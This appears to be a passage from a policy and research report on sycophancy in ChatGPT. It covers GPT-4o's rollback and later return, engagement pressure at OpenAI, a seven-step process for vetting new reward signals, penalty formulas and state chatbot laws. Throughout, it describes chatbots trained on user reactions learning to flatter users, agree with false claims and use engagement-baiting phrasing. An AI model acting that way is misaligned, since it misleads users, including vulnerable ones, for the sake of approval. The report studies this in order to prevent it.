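OpenAI's record on announcing updates is better. TechRound's *ChatGPT has been flattering you and it could be costing your business* describes March 2026 release notes in which OpenAI quoted the phrases it was trying to remove from GPT-5.3. The August 2026 card lists separate results for the May and June updates to GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI used to describe small releases like these in a line or two.

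Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI announces every change. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 API tests of GPT-5 with tests of the same API model from mid-August. The model showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, and roughly the reverse in October. They treat this as a warning about unannounced changes by companies.

A simpler explanation may be that OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to handle distress better, since the API model is meant to match the one in ChatGPT. OpenAI later published tests comparing the new version with the 15 August version, and these dates are almost the same as those above. If this update was the cause, OpenAI disclosed the change, but a researcher who relied on the model's name would still have been badly misled.

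### The return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu, and many users were furious. Surge AI, a company that supplies human evaluations of models, describes people online who found GPT-4o more personable and GPT-5 stiff and robotic. Within a day Altman said GPT-4o would come back, and paying users could soon select it again.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o because people missed it, just after reporting that it scored nearly three times worse than its replacement on sycophancy. The restored model, which was not HH, did badly in Kirgis and colleagues' audit two months later.

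We can't infer from the backlash over GPT-4o's removal how much of the model's appeal was sycophancy, because users had other reasons to object. GPT-4o's warmth and familiar style had value apart from its flattery, and people had built habits around a product that disappeared overnight. A commenter in *Adam Newgas's Shortform*, a forum thread, compared OpenAI to a cigarette company that had cut off its addicts and then caved, which is unfair to some of those users. The same commenter thought OpenAI had botched the GPT-5 launch, leaving users with lower limits and worse models. Mowshowitz judged that the fast version of GPT-5 was not much better than GPT-4o apart from its personality and reduced sycophancy, "and the sycophancy still isn't great".

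On 15 August 2025 OpenAI also made GPT-5 itself warmer, adding touches such as "Good question", and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In November it released GPT-5.1, with more preset personalities and a fast version that was warmer by default. The wider choice of presets kept OpenAI's April 2025 promise to let users choose a personality, and a user who picks a blunt one may well get less flattery. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth can make a model more sycophantic, so a friendly personality carries some risk.

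OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could be hundreds of thousands of people. By then most users had switched to other models or had never known how to switch back, so retiring GPT-4o did OpenAI much less harm than it would have in August 2025.

### The pressure to raise usage

The clearest sign that reducing sycophancy might hurt OpenAI commercially is the "Code Orange" that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared in October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

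A growth target doesn't prove that anyone made ChatGPT more sycophantic to meet it, since companies can also attract users with better search or faster answers. But flattery was one known way to get people to return. In the same month, OpenAI made a major safety update and urgently called for more daily use, and the teams making the model warmer had to satisfy both demands.

In its March 2026 release notes, OpenAI said it was trying to remove "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…", which invites the user to send another message. TechRound treats this as flattery, although a cliffhanger is a different technique. OpenAI deserves credit for publicly naming the habit. But eleven months after the rollback, ChatGPT had picked up another way of talking that could raise engagement without improving its answers, which suggests that the pull towards such habits had continued.

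Sycophancy in ChatGPT's default model almost certainly fell by a large amount in August 2025, since OpenAI's measurements and an independent audit both found a drop. The evidence that it stayed down is much weaker. The improvement also seems to have hurt OpenAI's popularity, at least for a while, and OpenAI undid some of it by restoring GPT-4o and making its successors warmer. How much it undid is unknown, but OpenAI could find out by running its 2025 sycophancy test, with the same messages and grader, on every default model it has released since.

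## How should a new reward source be vetted before it ships?

Before releasing HH, OpenAI tested its changes separately, ran offline evaluations and an A/B test, and had expert staff try the model. A better process could keep these checks, but it would also need to measure sycophancy at each stage and have a rule for what happens when staff object. The seven steps below add both. No developer has published a trial of the whole sequence, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

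| Step | Fault it can reveal | Main cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the signal | A reward that favours agreeing with mistaken users | Days of staff time | Partly tested: reward gaps predicted how best-of-N selection changed sycophancy |
| Train at several weights | A sudden rise in bad behaviour | Extra training runs | Tested at Meta with heart reactions, but not for sycophancy |
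| Test changes alone and together | Small faults that add up | More training runs | Plausible: it follows from theory and fits OpenAI's account |
| Use independent measures | Bad answers that users like | New tests and graders | Tested in one small experiment |
| Limit reward scores | A model that exploits the reward model's mistakes | Very little | One failed version at Meta |
| Let objections block a launch | Problems that no test covers | Delays, often needless | Plausible: it rests mainly on the April update |
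| Release in stages | Rare or unexpected harm | Slower launches and spare servers | Common practice, but untested for sycophancy |

Suppose a developer wants to reward answers when the user comes back the next day, which Han and colleagues mention as one signal a developer could choose. Its advantage over clicks is that it covers every user, while very few users press a button. The pass marks below are illustrative. A real developer should set its own before seeing any results, because it will be tempted to relax them afterwards.

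### 1. Audit the signal

Han and colleagues recommend choosing a signal that is plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. These conditions are sensible, but a signal can meet all three and still reward agreeing with users who are wrong.

Next-day return provides plenty of data but is an ambiguous sign of answer quality. Someone may come back because an answer was excellent, or because it was wrong and they need another one. The label also covers a whole day's answers, so if a user gets 30 answers on Tuesday and opens the app on Wednesday, all 30 count as successes. Habit probably explains most returns, since someone who uses a chatbot for work will often return on Tuesday but not on Saturday. Han and colleagues warn that retention and other signals not tied to particular answers can be much harder to model than hearts.

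The developer should therefore first check whether the answers affect return visits at all. It can predict return visits from each user's habits, the day of the week and the topic, then see whether adding the text of the answers improves the predictions for new users. The signal fails this check if the text doesn't improve them.

The next check tests whether the new reward model favours agreeing with users who are wrong. Staff collect messages containing a mistake, write an agreeing and a correcting answer to each, and score the answers with the model. Shapira and colleagues did this with public reward models and compared the highest scores as well as the averages, because a few very high-scoring answers can dominate training. The next-day reward passes if, in each of several subjects such as health, relationships and business plans, it favours agreement on no more of the messages than the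 developer's primary reward does. With 400 messages per subject, each measured share would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

Several people should judge whether each user is wrong, because an audit that relies on single opinions could miss a real bias. The *CharacterFlywheel* team at Meta found that single opinions could hide a reward model's improvement. The team had three annotators compare the same pairs of answers. Measured against one randomly chosen annotator's labels, the model's accuracy was 59.0% both before and after training. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, it rose from 66.8% to 70.9%.

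If the audit finds a bias in some kinds of conversation, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend rebalancing the data so that those conversations count for less. They sort conversations by subject, whether the user is right, and how open the user seems to disagreement. The advice is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model on rebalanced data.

Persona vectors, which represent traits as directions in a model's internal activity, offer a way to screen the data with fewer resources. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can extract a vector from a plain-language description of a trait. Chen and colleagues proposed using these vectors to flag training examples that would push a model towards an unwanted trait.

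To vet next-day return as a reward, staff would measure how far each answer lies along the sycophancy direction. If answers followed by a return lie further along it than the rest, the reward will probably encourage sycophancy. Finding no such difference would be less informative, because a single direction may miss some forms of sycophancy, and Blank and colleagues found that removing flagged examples barely reduced sycophancy in their model.

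Meta used a simpler check, comparing how often features such as emoji or the phrase "I feel like" appeared in preferred and rejected answers. A developer could add phrases such as "great question" to the comparison in minutes.

A reward for next-day return would probably fail this audit. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they were more likely to reuse a chatbot that took their side, and someone who is rightly told to see a doctor may not come back. The remaining steps assume that the reward passes.

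### 2. Train with it at several weights

The developer should next train otherwise identical models with different weights on the new reward, including zero, and plot sycophancy against the weight. Han and colleagues varied the weight on a reward based on users' heart reactions and concluded that such comparisons were effective at limiting over-optimisation. They plotted helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, but not sycophancy.

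The developer could measure sycophancy with SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages that Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed to elicit it. The messages vary in subject, stakes, how open the user seems to correction, and the kind of pressure applied, such as flattery or hostility. If two models each agree inappropriately with about 10% of the messages, chance will rarely shift the measured difference between them by more than 1.5 percentage points.

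The next-day reward passes if inappropriate agreement rises by no more than 2 points over the zero-weight model, both at the proposed weight and at twice that weight. Testing at twice the weight provides a safety margin, because the theory predicts that agreement can rise steeply over a small range of weights. The test runs must also be as long as the final training run. When Li and colleagues gave a small model a silly extra reward, lowering its weight only delayed the collapse, so a short run could have looked fine.

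Four runs on the scale of Meta's would take between four and eight days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, they would cost roughly $75,000 to $150,000. A larger model would cost more, but this is a small expense for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

### 3. Test each change alone, then all together

Suppose the update also includes fresher data and a new memory feature. The developer trains a separate model with each change alone and another with all three. If only the combined model fails, the developer removes one change at a time to find out which matters most. The whole process takes up to eight runs, including one with no changes.

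OpenAI already tested changes separately and then evaluated the combined model, so a company like it would mostly need to add the runs that remove one change. The combined model must meet the same 2-point limit as each change did alone, because three changes that each add 2 points might together add 6 or more.

Small increases can also add up across updates. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and five rises of 2 points would total 10 points. The developer should also compare every candidate with a fixed older version and limit the total increase.

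Staff should run these tests with memory switched on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, putting a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by almost 7 points. Earlier conversation with a user who had a distinct personality also raised it, even when a different user asked the question. Long analytical text with no personal content lowered it slightly.

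Ready-made synthetic users make memory easier to test. Lambert had pointed out that staff would need to invent users with realistic histories, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues took theirs from a public collection of 1,000 synthetic people, and even mismatched histories had an effect. Real users' histories are longer and stranger, so passing a test with synthetic ones is only moderately reassuring.

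### 4. Judge the result by measures not built from the same signal

If a developer trains a model on whether users return the next day and then uses the same measure in an A/B test, a good result shows only that the training worked. Han and colleagues recommend using their model that predicts heart reactions in release decisions only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction-following and safety.

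Measures can come from different data and still miss the same problem. Over 15 versions of Meta's character chatbot, the share of responses with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. Both changes may well have been improvements, but a sycophantic chatbot would also sound positive and avoid lecturing people. The main response measures that *CharacterFlywheel* lists do not include agreement with false claims.

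For the next-day reward, three measures would be harder to satisfy with flattery:

- **Pressure.** The new model keeps correct answers after "Are you sure?" at least as often as the current one.
- **Needless contradiction.** It challenges users who are right no more often than the current model does.
- **Later outcomes.** A month after asking for advice, users are at least as likely to say that it turned out well.

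Tests of the first two kinds take little effort to run once staff have written them, though the developer should not use the same grader for training and evaluation. The survey is slow and many people would ignore it, but it comes closest to measuring what the developer presumably hopes next-day returns measure. Naveed and Fain's experiment supports this step, because published tests revealed a sycophantic version that user satisfaction did not reveal. But that version came from a system prompt, so nobody has yet shown that such tests detect sycophancy caused by a new training reward.

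### 5. Watch for reward scores that diverge or rise too high

After its failed twelfth version, Meta decided to keep win rates (how often the reward model prefers the new version's answer) below 65% and ideally around 60%. Elsewhere, the *CharacterFlywheel* paper gives a looser limit of 70%.

Neither figure has much support, but there is good reason to distrust very high scores. A reward model is trained on conversations with earlier versions, and its accuracy can fall quickly when the conversations change. Meta's September 2024 reward model picked the preferred answer 72.5% of the time on written-out conversations from its own batch of data, but only 57.2% of the time on October's. In live chats with annotators, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is roughly chance. Optimizing heavily for such a model's scores may mostly exploit its errors.

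A gap between two reward models may be a better warning, because models trained on different conversations are less likely to share the same errors. V12's win rates differed by 27 points between users' chats and internal ones. Meta now treats a large gap as a warning sign, but the paper sets no limit for it. A limit of 15 points would have stopped V12, but that is weak evidence for the limit because it was chosen to fit that failure.

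For the next-day reward, the developer could train two reward models on different groups of users and use only one of them to train the chatbot. The candidate chatbot would fail if its win rate under that reward model exceeded 65%, or was more than 15 points above its win rate under the other. Training the second reward model takes little compute compared with training the chatbot.

This check would miss any flattery that brings people back, because both reward models would learn to reward it and their scores would rise together.

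### 6. Let qualitative objections block a launch

Expert testers can notice things that nobody thought to measure. For their objections to affect the launch decision, the developer should record them before anyone sees the A/B results, and hold the launch until someone has tested the specific complaint. For example, testers might say that a model trained on whether users return the next day praises everything. A good return rate wouldn't show whether they are right, so staff would need to give the new model and the current one the same mediocre poems and business plans and compare the replies.

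A new reward source passes once every objection has been tested and every confirmed fault has been fixed. Someone outside the product team should decide whether a test has resolved an objection, because the people running the launch will want it to go ahead.

False alarms are the main drawback. At the invented rates used earlier for testers' complaints, the developer would pause 35 of every 100 candidates, and 27 of those pauses would be unnecessary. The developer could tolerate that if each pause led to two days of testing, but not if it led to two months of meetings.

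The April update is the main evidence for this step, but one case can't show how often testers are right. A developer that recorded every tester objection and what happened afterwards would have a useful estimate of that rate after a few dozen launches. OpenAI has promised to let such objections block a launch but has not published such a record.

### 7. Release in stages, with a rollback ready

OpenAI released HH to all of ChatGPT's users over two days. A slower release gives staff time to find problems that appear only in real use. Meta usually gave a new version to 10% of users for a week and compared them with another 10% who kept the old one.

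With 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, a release to 1% of them would reach 5 million people. If 0.07% of those people showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, as in OpenAI's later sample, that would be about 3,500 people. That group is large enough to detect a rise in bad responses from, say, 5% to 7%, as long as someone examines its conversations separately. But the release would also expose thousands of vulnerable people to an unproven model, which is a strong reason to complete the other steps first.

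The model trained on whether users return the next day would go to 1% of users for two weeks, then to 10% for another two. It would fail if either stage showed a statistically significant increase in bad responses in conversations about a crisis, a delusion or a risky decision. The developer should keep the old version running throughout so that it can switch users back within minutes, whereas OpenAI's rollback took about a day.

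The previous version should pass the same sycophancy tests as the new one, because the developer may have to restore it. When OpenAI withdrew the April update, HH, it restored the previous version, GG, which users had already criticised for flattery. A slow release does not help if staff track the wrong metrics. For example, HH did well in a small A/B test before its release.

### Using a signal that fails

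A developer may still want to keep the useful part of a reward that favours agreement. One option is to subtract points whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making such agreement more common than it was in the starting model:

penalty = the larger of 0 and (1/β) × ln(M_agree ÷ M_correct)

M_agree is the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting model's agreeing answers to a prompt, and M_correct is the same average over its correcting answers. Of the models that meet the limit, this penalty gives the one closest to what training would otherwise have produced, so it should keep as much of the reward's improvement as possible.

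In the earlier worked example, with half the weight on user feedback and a β of 5, an agreeing answer earned a reward of 0.75 and a correcting one 0.65. The penalty is therefore the difference, 0.10, which reduces agreement from 29.2% to 20%, the starting model's rate.

With a feedback weight of 0.3, the formula gives no penalty, because training already cuts agreement from 20% to 13.2%. But 13.2% is still four times the rate without the feedback reward. A developer should therefore base the limit on the version that people are already using. In this example, meeting that limit would require a penalty of 0.3.

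The penalty also controls only how often the model agrees. In the example where one agreeing answer in a hundred was especially charming, a penalty of 1.7 would bring agreement back from 88% to 20%, but nearly all the remaining agreeing answers would be especially charming.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. They have not tested their own minimal penalty in training. Its biggest weakness is that it needs a reliable detector of agreement. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to endorse false beliefs in ways the detector misses, such as by leaving out objections.

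Another option is to use the reward model only to rank answers. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* generated several answers to each prompt, scored them mainly with a preference model and partly with predictions of user reactions, and kept the best one if it scored above a threshold. It then trained the chatbot to imitate the answers it kept.

Ranking is gentler than direct reinforcement learning because it limits how much more likely an answer can become in each round. If the developer picks the best of four answers, that limit is a factor of four, however high the answer scores. Direct reinforcement learning has no such limit. Repeated ranking can still have a large effect, since five rounds could in principle make an answer about 1,000 times as likely. Han and colleagues used repeated best-of-four selection, and their model still learned to say needless goodbyes.

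As a further safeguard, they suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness, though they left this for future work. This would restrain sycophancy only if unwarranted agreement lowered the helpfulness score.

The safest way to use data on next-day returns is to diagnose problems. The developer trains a model to predict whether a user will return the next day, uses it to find conversations after which people are unlikely to come back, and has staff read them. Staff can then fix the problem if users leave because the chatbot misunderstood them, but leave the answer alone if it told them an unwelcome truth.

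### Should developers train on users' reactions at all?

Most of these steps would be unnecessary if developers followed Emmett Shear's position that rewards should never come from users. This rule is defensible because a developer can't list in advance everything a click might reward. Han and colleagues similarly argue that the effects of this kind of reward are harder to interpret because users, rather than researchers, define it.

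The case for using user reactions anyway is that hired raters may not want what users want. Because raters don't have to use the answer, they may prefer a long, careful reply that a user would find useless.

The evidence also suggests that removing users' reactions from the reward would not eliminate sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in preference data that the crowdworkers who produced HH-RLHF favoured agreeable answers slightly more than Chatbot Arena's volunteers did. Shapira and colleagues think their results support replacing human feedback with written rules or supervision by other models, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that automated judges told to reward values such as supportiveness also made a model a little more sycophantic.

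Since every source of feedback has this weakness, a total ban on users' reactions seems too strict. But a new signal should pass an audit before it becomes a direct reward. Until then, developers can use it for ranking or diagnosis. Complaints deserve more trust than approval because a thumbs-down can direct staff to a factual error, which they can check before they train on it.

### What outsiders have demanded

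Several of these steps resemble proposals from outside the industry. In November 2025, Georgetown Law (2025) published 17 proposals to reduce the risks of sycophancy. They include independent audits, a record of who authorised each release, experiments comparing short and long memory, and publishing sycophancy tests before a launch. The proposal most relevant to April's reward is that companies audit their training data "for implicit or explicit rewards for agreement or flattery".

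On 9 December 2025, a coalition of 42 state Attorneys General (2025) sent 16 demands to OpenAI, Meta, Google and ten other named recipients. Citing OpenAI's account, they describe rewards based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an example of how training can cause sycophancy. Some of the demands, including those on product recalls, independent audits and publishing test results before launch, closely follow Georgetown's wording.

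In their letter, the attorneys general did not ask companies to audit the training data for rewards. A company could probably comply without examining a new reward before training on it, provided the finished model passed its tests. They did ask companies to train everyone who provides human feedback on the company's sycophancy policy. A company could do this for a few thousand contractors, but not for hundreds of millions of people who can click a button. Taken literally, the demand would rule out using clicks as human feedback.

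The attorneys general asked the companies to commit to the changes by 16 January 2026. No company appears to have publicly accepted all of them, and OpenAI's recent system cards contain no sycophancy scores. The states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026, which should be harder for the company to ignore than a letter.

The demands have had a more visible effect on proposed laws, mainly those protecting children. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the letter in *SB 1119* (2026), its July 2026 analysis of a state bill. At that stage, the bill would have required companies to stop companion chatbots from giving children "excessively sycophantic" responses and to undergo annual independent audits. The audit reports would have gone to the state's attorney general and stayed confidential, although approved researchers could have seen some of the data.

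The bill defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of "optimizing engagement". A company that trained a children's chatbot on whether users came back the next day would have trouble arguing that its flattery fell outside that definition. It might have a better defence if it had trained the chatbot for accuracy and the flattery was accidental, even if the answers were just as bad. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's obligations too prescriptive and burdensome.

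*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of child-safety bills in September, including limits on chatbot sessions. SB 1119 had proposed a one-hour limit on a child's conversation with a chatbot, but bills often change in their last weeks, so the final law may differ from the bill's July wording on sycophancy and audits.

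New York's legislature went further and passed a bill that would prohibit AI companions from engaging in "flattery or sycophancy" with anyone under 18, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. The bill still needed Governor Kathy Hochul's approval when Bloomberg Government published *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The Business Council of New York State called the bill unworkable and said it would effectively ban minors from using increasingly essential tools. A total ban on flattery would be hard to apply because courts would have to decide when praise, such as for a child's drawing, became unlawful.

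State companion-chatbot laws in force mostly require reminders that the user is talking to an AI, procedures for users at risk of suicide, and protections for minors, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*. These laws largely leave companies free to choose the rewards they train their chatbots on.
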